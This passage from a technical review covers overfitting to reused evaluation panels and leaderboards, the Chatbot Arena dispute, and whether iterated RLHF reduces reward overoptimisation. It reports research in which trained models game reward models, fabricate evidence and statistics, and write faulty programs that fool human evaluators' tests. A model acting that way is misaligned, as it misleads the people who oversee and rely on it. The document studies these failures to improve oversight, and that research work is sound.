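A reusable holdout adds noise only when it's needed. The developer experiments freely with one panel but can use a second, held-out panel only through software that Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout. For each variant, the software compares the two panels' averages. If they are close, the developer learns only that. If they are far apart, the developer has overfitted to the first panel and gets a noisy score instead. The number of variants the software can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out panel, as long as the developer overfits fewer times than a limit that grows with the square of the panel's size.

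Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements. It stores a contestant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so the contestant can't tell how far the submission fell short.

A margin of 0.05 allows only about 20 improvements, however many times the contestant tries. Blum and Hardt's proof counts the bits needed to write down everything the contestant has seen. For 10,000 submissions this is about 430 bits, whereas reporting every exact score from a panel of 1,000 could take about 100,000 bits. They show that for k submissions and a panel of n people, the error grows roughly as the cube root of (log k) / n.

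The table compares the methods for a panel of 1,000. It again omits constants, so the growth from one column to the next is more reliable than small differences between rows.

| Method | 100 variants | 10,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed variants, exact scores | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive variants, exact scores | 0.32 | no guarantee |
| Adaptive variants, noisy scores | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Adaptive variants, Ladder | 0.17 | 0.21 |

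The Ladder works well with many variants partly because it guarantees only the accuracy of the best score so far. The developer learns almost nothing about the other scores. When Blum and Hardt repeated their attack against a version that sets its own margin, the final score was no further off than the score of the luckiest random list would be. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker collects only a handful of useful lists.

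No method can do much better than the top row. Blum and Hardt proved that a leaderboard's error can't fall below the order of √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance. Bassily and colleagues attribute a stricter limit for adaptive variants to Hardt and Ullman and to Steinke and Ullman. If raters can differ in enough ways, keeping the error at α takes at least about √k/α raters, while the best known method needs √k/α². For 100 variants and an error of 0.1, the necessary panel is therefore somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people.

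Hardt, Steinke and Ullman also showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions from a sample of n people. For a panel of 1,000 people that is a million variants, and the raters would quit long before judging that many. The limit matters more for stored labels, which software can query millions of times.

All of these remedies require somebody to keep track of what the developer has already learned. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, because each account gets its own record of improvements. A company with ten teams testing on the same users would have the same problem if the teams shared their findings but each had its own Ladder.

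### Reused test sets in practice

These bounds describe what a determined attacker could do. Ordinary competitors seem to do far less damage. In one Kaggle competition on photo quality, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, which the public leaderboard scored on 3,600 photos. Ignoring constants, the error bound is 0.70 under the adaptive formula and 0.05 under the formula for fixed submissions. Blum and Hardt compared the leaderboard with results on 8,400 photos the organisers had held back. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on the held-back photos, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

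That's only one competition, and Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Kaggle's final results frequently revealed significant overfitting. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues think this was probably because the new images were slightly harder, not because researchers had overfitted to the old ones. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and each improvement on the old test set came with an even larger one on the new. If researchers had been overfitting, their latest gains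 should have mostly disappeared on the new images.

A developer could misread a fresh panel's scores in the same way, because a drop may only mean that the new raters are stricter. To check, the developer can also show the new raters an older variant that never went through selection based on the first panel's scores, and see whether its score drops by as much.

Blum and Hardt suggest that there is so little overfitting because many analysts use the test set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best, which is in effect what the Ladder algorithm does.

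Similarity between models probably helps too, because chance separates the scores of a thousand similar models much less than those of a thousand different ones. Blum and Hardt noticed that the best photo submissions failed on roughly the same photos. If two models differ on only 5% of 3,600 photos, chance moves the gap between their scores by about 0.4 percentage points. If each were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, chance would move the gap by about 0.9 points.

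Both explanations depend on how people happen to work, so neither guarantees protection. An automated system that tries thousands of very different variants and keeps every tiny gain would behave much more like the attacker than like the typical Kaggle contestant.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The closest case with human evaluators is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry statistical model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

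*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many variants privately and could choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

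In a simulation of private testing by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of 20 variants added about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. When they tried it on the real site, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

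LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. In its own analysis, LMArena found a selection effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which faded as new votes came in.

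A rough calculation supports the operators on how much luck can raise a score. After 3,000 votes in an even contest, chance moves a score by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Gains of 50 or 100 points require variants that voters like to different degrees. The variants in the simulation by Singh and colleagues did differ in this way, so part of the gain was not luck.

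The operators see that part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But voters can prefer a variant for bad reasons as well as good ones. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." New votes would remove any luck from such a model's score, but not the gains from customisation, whether those came from better answers or a more appealing style.

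Singh and colleagues also tested what companies could gain from the data the site shares with them. They trained three copies of a model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against another model. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. This suggests that the training taught them something specific to Arena, though perhaps only how to answer the kinds of questions its visitors ask. LMArena replied that the experiment involved no human votes, since another language model had judged the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models learned to exploit people.

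Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. Instead, in September 2025 Arena began marking the score of any model that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after release (*Leaderboard Changelog*). Arena's rules as of October 2026 (*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*) still let companies test several variants and withdraw them, but a company that gets an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year.

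The "preliminary" label addresses luck in the votes, which was the smaller part of the possible gain. It also suits Arena better than it would a fixed panel, because Arena's voters keep changing and a company has little chance to learn any particular voter's quirks.

### What fresh raters can reveal

Suppose a new variant scores 70% with the panel that helped select it, while an older, unselected variant scores 50%. A fresh panel gives them 62% and 50%. About 8 of the 20 points came from fitting the first panel. The other 12 could come from better quality or from flattery that works on nearly everyone, and recruiting more raters of the same kind won't show which.

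The developer also must not use the fresh panel to choose which version to launch. If the developer shows a panel of 1,000 raters ten equally good finalists and launches the favourite, the winning score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. This small error grows if the developer keeps revising the product and returning to the same panel.

Arena has found a bias that new voters wouldn't remove. In May 2026 it reported that votes in one type of contest favoured whichever model was on the left. Arena knew which model had been on the left, so it was able to estimate the advantage and adjust the scores. Correcting in the same way for answers that are persuasive but wrong requires knowing which answers are wrong, and a panel that finds them persuasive can't identify them.

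Changing the raters every round can even make shared weaknesses easier to find. For example, a misleading phrase might persuade 52% of people while an honest one persuades 50%. In a panel of 1,000, that difference is barely larger than the chance error of 1.6 points, and asking the same people again adds little evidence about whether the phrase works on everyone else. Ten fresh panels amount to 10,000 people, which reduces the chance error to 0.5 points and makes the misleading phrase's advantage easy to see.

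## Do more rounds of human feedback make RLHF safer?

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers generated by an earlier version of the policy. As training changes the policy, it starts producing answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. The usual remedy is iterated RLHF, in which developers periodically have people compare the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on the new comparisons and then continue training the policy.

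In simulations, more rounds of feedback reduce overoptimisation, although each round tends to help less than the one before. The judge in those simulations is another model, whose verdicts are correct by definition. The simulations can therefore show that extra rounds bring the reward model closer to its judge, but not whether this also brings the system closer to the truth.

### The curves for a single round

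The research on this starts with the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. Their "gold" reward model, which stood in for people, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The proxy reward models that imitated it had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. If we write d for √KL, the distance from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed

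$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with different values of α and β for each method and reward model.

The bracket is the average gain in gold score per unit of distance. α sets how large that gain is early on, and β sets how fast it shrinks. Under reinforcement learning, for instance, the average gain falls by β each time the distance grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Gao and colleagues think that selection for noise lowers α. They attribute β mostly to answers so unlike the training data that what the reward model learned no longer applies.

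Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β ln d − β, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train further against them before quality fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

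We can't compare the two curves at the same d, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting policy already gives, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

They also tested whether a KL penalty could prevent overoptimisation. In their set-up, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Fresh feedback is supposed to produce a better policy at any given KL distance from the initial policy, and the penalty didn't do this.

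### The prediction for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning curve to predict what repeated feedback would achieve. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal stretches and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each stretch then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and k of them gain

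$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

This is βd ln k more than one round would achieve over the same distance. The α term doesn't change, so fresh feedback doesn't recover what the system loses by selecting for noise.

The formula also tells us how far to train. Each stretch works best at a length of exp(α/β − 1), so the best total distance is

$$d^* = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

which grows in proportion to k. So does the gold score at that distance, which is βd*.

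The table works this through for α = 1 and β = 0.3. These values are only illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at d = 10 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Best total distance | 10.3 | 41.2 |
| Gold score at the best distance | 3.1 | 12.4 |

A developer who trained to 41.2 in a single round would get a gold score of −4.8, which is worse than not training at all.

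This result depends heavily on the assumption that α and β stay the same in every round. For that to hold, each new reward model has to be as good near the current policy as the first one was near the starting policy. That presumably takes a full new dataset each time, so four rounds would need about four times as many labels. The formula doesn't show that splitting one dataset across four rounds would help.

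Adding the distances means assuming that the policy keeps moving in a straight line. Gao and colleagues based this assumption on how KL grew within single training runs and had not tested it over several rounds.

The formula must also fail when k is large. At d = 10, it predicts a gold score of about 24 for a thousand rounds, and the prediction keeps growing without limit as the rounds get shorter. This happens because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they don't know.

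### Four rounds in simulation

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The researchers then trained a proxy reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters on these choices, and trained a small language model against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

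In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once KL passed about 200 nats (d ≈ 14). By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round started from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with every round, but most methods gained little after the third. Every version tested still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round.

The results depended heavily on what each round reused from earlier rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, was less effective but still far better than a single round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not match pooling the data when the reward models were small, though some combinations of larger ones came close.

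The choice of starting policy mattered even more. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four even though the reward model kept getting new data. They attributed this to the long training narrowing the range of answers the policy gave. Starting each round partway between the old policy and the new one produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

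These results confirm Gao and colleagues' prediction that fresh feedback raises the gold score at a given distance, but they don't show that the best distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The formula describes a policy that keeps moving away from its starting point, whereas the most successful policies here restarted from that point each round.

The version that kept going is closer to the formula, but its rounds had a fixed length and ran well past the point where quality began to fall. The formula also predicts a bad result when rounds run too long. With the illustrative numbers above, a round that runs to a distance of 30 instead of 10.3 lowers the gold score by 0.6, and four such rounds lower it by 2.4. Extra rounds only help if the developer stops each one before quality starts to fall, or undoes the damage before starting the next.

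### More rounds or just more labels?

By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had been trained on four times as many comparisons as the first-round model. Some of the improvement must have come from the extra labels, but we don't know how much.

More labels help even without extra rounds. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained reward models on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons, all collected before optimisation started. They then used best-of-64 sampling and measured the share of the gain in proxy score that had no matching gain in gold score. That share was 42% with 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

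The first round in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues may also have been unusually bad because it had only 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models started to become useful at 2,000, although the two set-ups differ in many ways. A developer who starts with a large dataset might see much less improvement from a second round.

However, the version that used only the newest comparisons had 1,000 in every round and still did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Since the number of labels was the same, it must matter which answers people judge. Comparisons of the policy's current answers give the reward model more information about its current mistakes than the same number of comparisons of older answers.

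The kind of feedback also matters. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories, using a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. They also started the reward model from the small model. They compared their results with how well the small model did when the expert scored its stories directly, which took far more expert judgements.

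When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. When it learned from the same number of full written assessments, the policy matched the result of direct expert scoring. Rewriting the reward model's grading instructions after each round, without changing its weights, achieved about 35% of the possible improvement, nearly all of it by the end of the first update. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how much the reward model has learned.

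A developer can also check some answers during training instead of waiting for a round to end. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the proxy score with the gold score for a random sample of answers, and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They set the penalty so that its size multiplied by the chance of a check stayed constant.

With checks on 20% of answers and small penalties, the final policy beat the starting policy in 71.4% of comparisons. With checks on 2% and large penalties, it won 67.2%, barely more than the 66.6% it won without checks. This seems to be partly because a few very large penalties dominated the updates and made training erratic. But the frequent checks used ten times as many gold judgements, which would be very expensive if people made them.

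*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise found that updating the reward model during training gave better results than freezing it. That method also fed information from the policy into the reward model, so the improvement may not be due entirely to frequent updating.

### When retraining doesn't fix the reward model

The case for more rounds depends on the reward model learning from its mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining may instead reinforce those mistakes if the policy concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates. This can happen because the policy writes the answers that people compare, so it determines what the reward model learns about next.

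Their analysis asks what a policy would do if it took the next retraining into account. Besides the current reward, it would care about how each answer will shift the reward model's future scores. In a simplified form, this adds the term

$$-(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla r \rVert^2$$

where r is the answer's current score, U is its true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on the answer would change its own score. The term is negative for overrated answers, because their scores will drop once the judge has seen them. Ordinary RLHF leaves this term out and chases whatever scores well today.

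Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a small numerical simulation where they knew the true value of every action. Under ordinary iterated training, the policy first moved towards the best action and then drifted away, despite thousands of updates to the reward model. Adding the missing term as a penalty prevented the drift. The drift was most likely when the reward model's network was too small to represent the true values, and a larger network did substantially better.

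In a test with a language model of about a billion parameters, the penalised version won 440 comparisons against ordinary iterated training and lost 256. But it had used the judge to choose which answers to learn from, which the ordinary version couldn't do. A version without that advantage won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties. Both sides of these comparisons used repeated feedback, so the results don't show whether repeated feedback was worse than a single round.

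The failure in the simulation seems avoidable with a large enough reward model and enough pooled data. But fixing one set of exploits may leave others open. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write replies for a counselling service, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' judgements. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In a similar experiment on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

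Retraining the reward model on the bad habits already identified didn't stop the policy from exploiting it. It worked better to have another language model read a sample of replies every five training steps and write penalties for new habits as they appeared. This allowed up to 40 rounds of correction in a single run without new human labels, and the benchmark score ended at 3.80.

### Would enough rounds be enough?

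If the people giving feedback can't be fooled, there is a simple argument that repeated rounds should work. When the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, its flawed answers turn up in the next batch, people mark them down, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy is likely to give, and only until the next round.

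The main objection is that this could take far too many rounds. A few might be enough if the reward model generalizes well from people's corrections, but if it has to be trained on nearly every exploit separately, no realistic amount of human feedback will be enough. Researchers have spent years training neural networks on inputs designed to fool them, and the networks have become more robust but are still easy to attack. It isn't obvious why RLHF, which finds such inputs only as a by-product, should do better.

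A defender of RLHF can argue that it has worked well in practice and that more capable models seem to need less feedback to learn what people want. This argument is reasonable as long as feedback mainly brings out abilities the model already has. But training a model to do something better than any human would probably take much longer, which would give it more chances to exploit the reward model between rounds.

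A policy can also learn to deceive from a flawed reward model before people correct it. The next round of feedback might then remove the deceptive behaviour, or it might train the policy to deceive more skilfully. One way to reduce this risk is to return to the last good version of the policy whenever people find an exploit, then repeat the training with the corrected reward model. The final policy would never have received a reward for the exploits that people found. The results of Wolf and colleagues offer some support for this, since policies that went back to the start avoided damage that later feedback failed to repair. But this method requires repeating a lot of training and still relies on people noticing the exploit.

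### What happens with real people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had already reported overoptimisation with human raters. The researchers trained several models to summarise Reddit posts, each optimised to a different degree against the same reward model, and paid people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

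The raters in this case noticed problems that the reward model had not detected, so showing them the new summaries would have produced useful corrections. This is good evidence that repeated feedback can correct reward-model error, but it doesn't cover cases where the raters miss the problem too.

An earlier summarisation project by some of the same researchers collected feedback continuously while the model was training, which should have given them plenty of opportunity to correct mistakes. The model still ended up mostly copying sentences from the original text. The raters liked this, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor.

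For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining on everything collected so far. They also gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. The raters ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers changed several things at once, but the batches seem unlikely to have improved the raters' judgement. In this case, the project with more frequent feedback had the bigger problem with evaluator error, and working with the evaluators probably did more to fix it than extra rounds would have.

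The simulated studies can't detect this kind of problem because they assume the judge is always right. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, neither of the main proxy reward models could check facts. Policies trained against one of them learned to invent details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, and did so in 97–100% of tests. Policies trained against the other learned to avoid answering ordinary factual questions, and did so 67–98% of the time. A judge who looked things up would penalise both habits in the next round. But a judge who didn't, and who liked specific answers, would approve the inventions again, and the new labels would reinforce the reward model's tendency to score inventions highly.

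Extra rounds can increase the total amount of exploitation. In the illustrative four-round example, the judge's score rises from 3.1 to 12.4. If 80% of any gain is quality and 20% is evaluator error, quality rises from 2.5 to 9.9, but evaluator error also rises, from 0.6 to 2.5. Whether the result is safer depends on what the errors are. An extra 1.9 points of evaluator error may not matter much for a short story, but it could be dangerous in medical advice.

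### How developers use human feedback now

Human preferences no longer dominate this kind of training. Baldo and colleagues describe checkable rewards as the standard. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Flattery doesn't work on such a program, but a policy can still exploit gaps in the tests. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as counselling or fiction, developers often have a language model grade each response against a written list of criteria. A response gets credit only for qualities that the list's writers thought to include, which is why Baldo and colleagues think reward models based on human preferences are still worth using.

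Practical constraints limit how many rounds of human comparisons developers can buy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches. A small contract costs around $500,000. Developers want people to compare answers from the current model or a closely related one, for the same reason that fresh comparisons helped in the simulations. But they have to book raters for specialised subjects weeks ahead, and if the training team isn't ready when the data arrive, the comparisons become out of date. Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2, which went through 14 stages of data collection, as an example of the process visibly improving a model.

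Many teams avoid the expense by using AI-generated preferences or someone else's reward model. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders can't count those models' rounds of human feedback. The number may be small even when training involves constant feedback, because an AI judge can score millions of answers between batches of human comparisons. Any human errors the judge has learned will affect all of those scores.

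## Do people judge worse after a system has been trained on human judgement?

To find out whether people become easier to fool as training goes on, researchers have to show them a model's answers from before and after training and compare their judgements with the correct answers. Wen and colleagues did this for reading questions and programming problems, using about 150 hours of evaluators' time. People approved a larger share of the answers the model gave after training, but the share that was correct hardly rose.

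### Before and after training

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of difficult exercises, each with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

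The reading task used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the general one on about 38,700 Chatbot Arena votes, mostly on unrelated subjects.

For programming there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues used a rule instead. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried two or three simple tests on a program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. It predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

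The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but a typical passage is nearly 4,000 words long, about five times what most people can read in that time. The programming evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

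| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the general reading reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

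An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options is worse than chance. Evaluators seem to have rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones. Roughly half of the answers were wrong both before and after training, so a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers should have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6.

Both reading runs started from the same model, yet evaluators accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers in one sample and 46.7% in the other. The choice of questions and evaluators could therefore explain differences of a few points, but the rises of 18 to 24 points are much larger.

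Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators didn't cause the result. Evaluators also kept trying. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

### How wrong answers became convincing

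The reading model made up evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. After training, its made-up evidence was more relevant. In one argument about academic publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with detailed economic statistics it had fabricated, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, the arguments were consistent and their mistakes were subtler, such as a false causal claim.

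In programming, the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, usually three to five, although training had never included those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test.

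The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests, and the training had rewarded passing simple tests. The programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Here, the changes that made programs pass more tests and contain fewer common mistakes mostly removed the signs people use to spot a bad program, without fixing the program. The same changes normally improve a program when a programmer makes them.

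### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems in the reading experiments. The code cut the passages so short during training that nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

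A model in that position can rarely earn a reward by working out the right answer, but it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the run with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the shortened passages and kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

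In a reply published with the criticism, the original researchers said they had meant the reward models to be flawed, because people short of time can't check a long article either. They added that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that nobody had told the models to deceive or rewarded them for it. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper had described its training as standard and hadn't mentioned the missing passages.

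The reading figures are probably a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, since a developer would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. They are more informative about questions that a model can't answer and a judge can't check.

However, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and only human verdicts on its wrong answers would show whether it had. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. That experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, so the programming result is the stronger evidence.

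### Training on correct answers

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models only for correct answers. The reading model had to pick the right option, and the programming model's code had to pass all the official tests. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

In the control, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The control used the same kind of reinforcement learning, so the quality of the reward signal also matters, and optimisation pressure alone can't explain why people judged so much worse in the main experiment.

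The control is more convincing for programming, where evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. In reading, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward better arguments. Many evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which the study counted as not approving. The low false acceptance in reading was therefore partly due to weak arguments rather than better judgement.

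A model's work can become harder to judge even when its reward is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems, rewarding only the right final answer. They showed people solutions from the start of training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid.

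At the start of training, people could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones. They became slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. The solutions had grown longer and solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. People judged worse in this case because they couldn't follow the work, and nothing in the reward had encouraged the model to persuade them.

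Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions easy to check, using repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model learns to write solutions that the verifier finds convincing. Sometimes its instructions are to be helpful, and it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. At other times its instructions are to be sneaky, and the solutions have to be incorrect and convincing.
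3. The verifier starts again, with the new solutions added to its training data.

Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The model also solved many more problems than it had at the start, though fewer than the version trained only for correctness. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

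More rounds therefore improved or worsened human judgement, depending on what was rewarded. But the method requires problems with known answers, and the rounds involved no new human feedback. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has since used a second model to rewrite finished solutions so that they are easier to check. It leaves studies with people to future work.

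### One batch of feedback was enough

Wen and colleagues fixed every reward before training began, so the models learned to mislead people without any new rounds of human feedback. The programming reward contained no individual human verdicts, and the only observation about people it used was that they try a few simple tests. The model still learned to write faulty programs that passed tests it had not been trained on.

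This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis that few rounds mean little exploitation. Limiting later rounds wouldn't have helped here, but better information in the first batch of feedback, or less training against it, might have.

The study doesn't show how the damage grows, because it compared the model at only two points, before and after training. Between them, human error could have risen steadily, jumped early and then levelled off, or peaked and started to fall. Kirchner and colleagues measured three points, but their reward came from an answer key. Neither study tracked human error over successive rounds of human feedback.

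As a rough guess, retraining on a second round of labels would have reinforced the invented evidence, because the reading evaluators, working under the same conditions, would have marked about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers as right. Another round would have helped only if the evaluators could see what was wrong, as the raters in the 2020 summarisation experiments could.

More time would probably help the evaluators judge correctly. The correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers can settle these questions. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had an extra half hour or were professional programmers.

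### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

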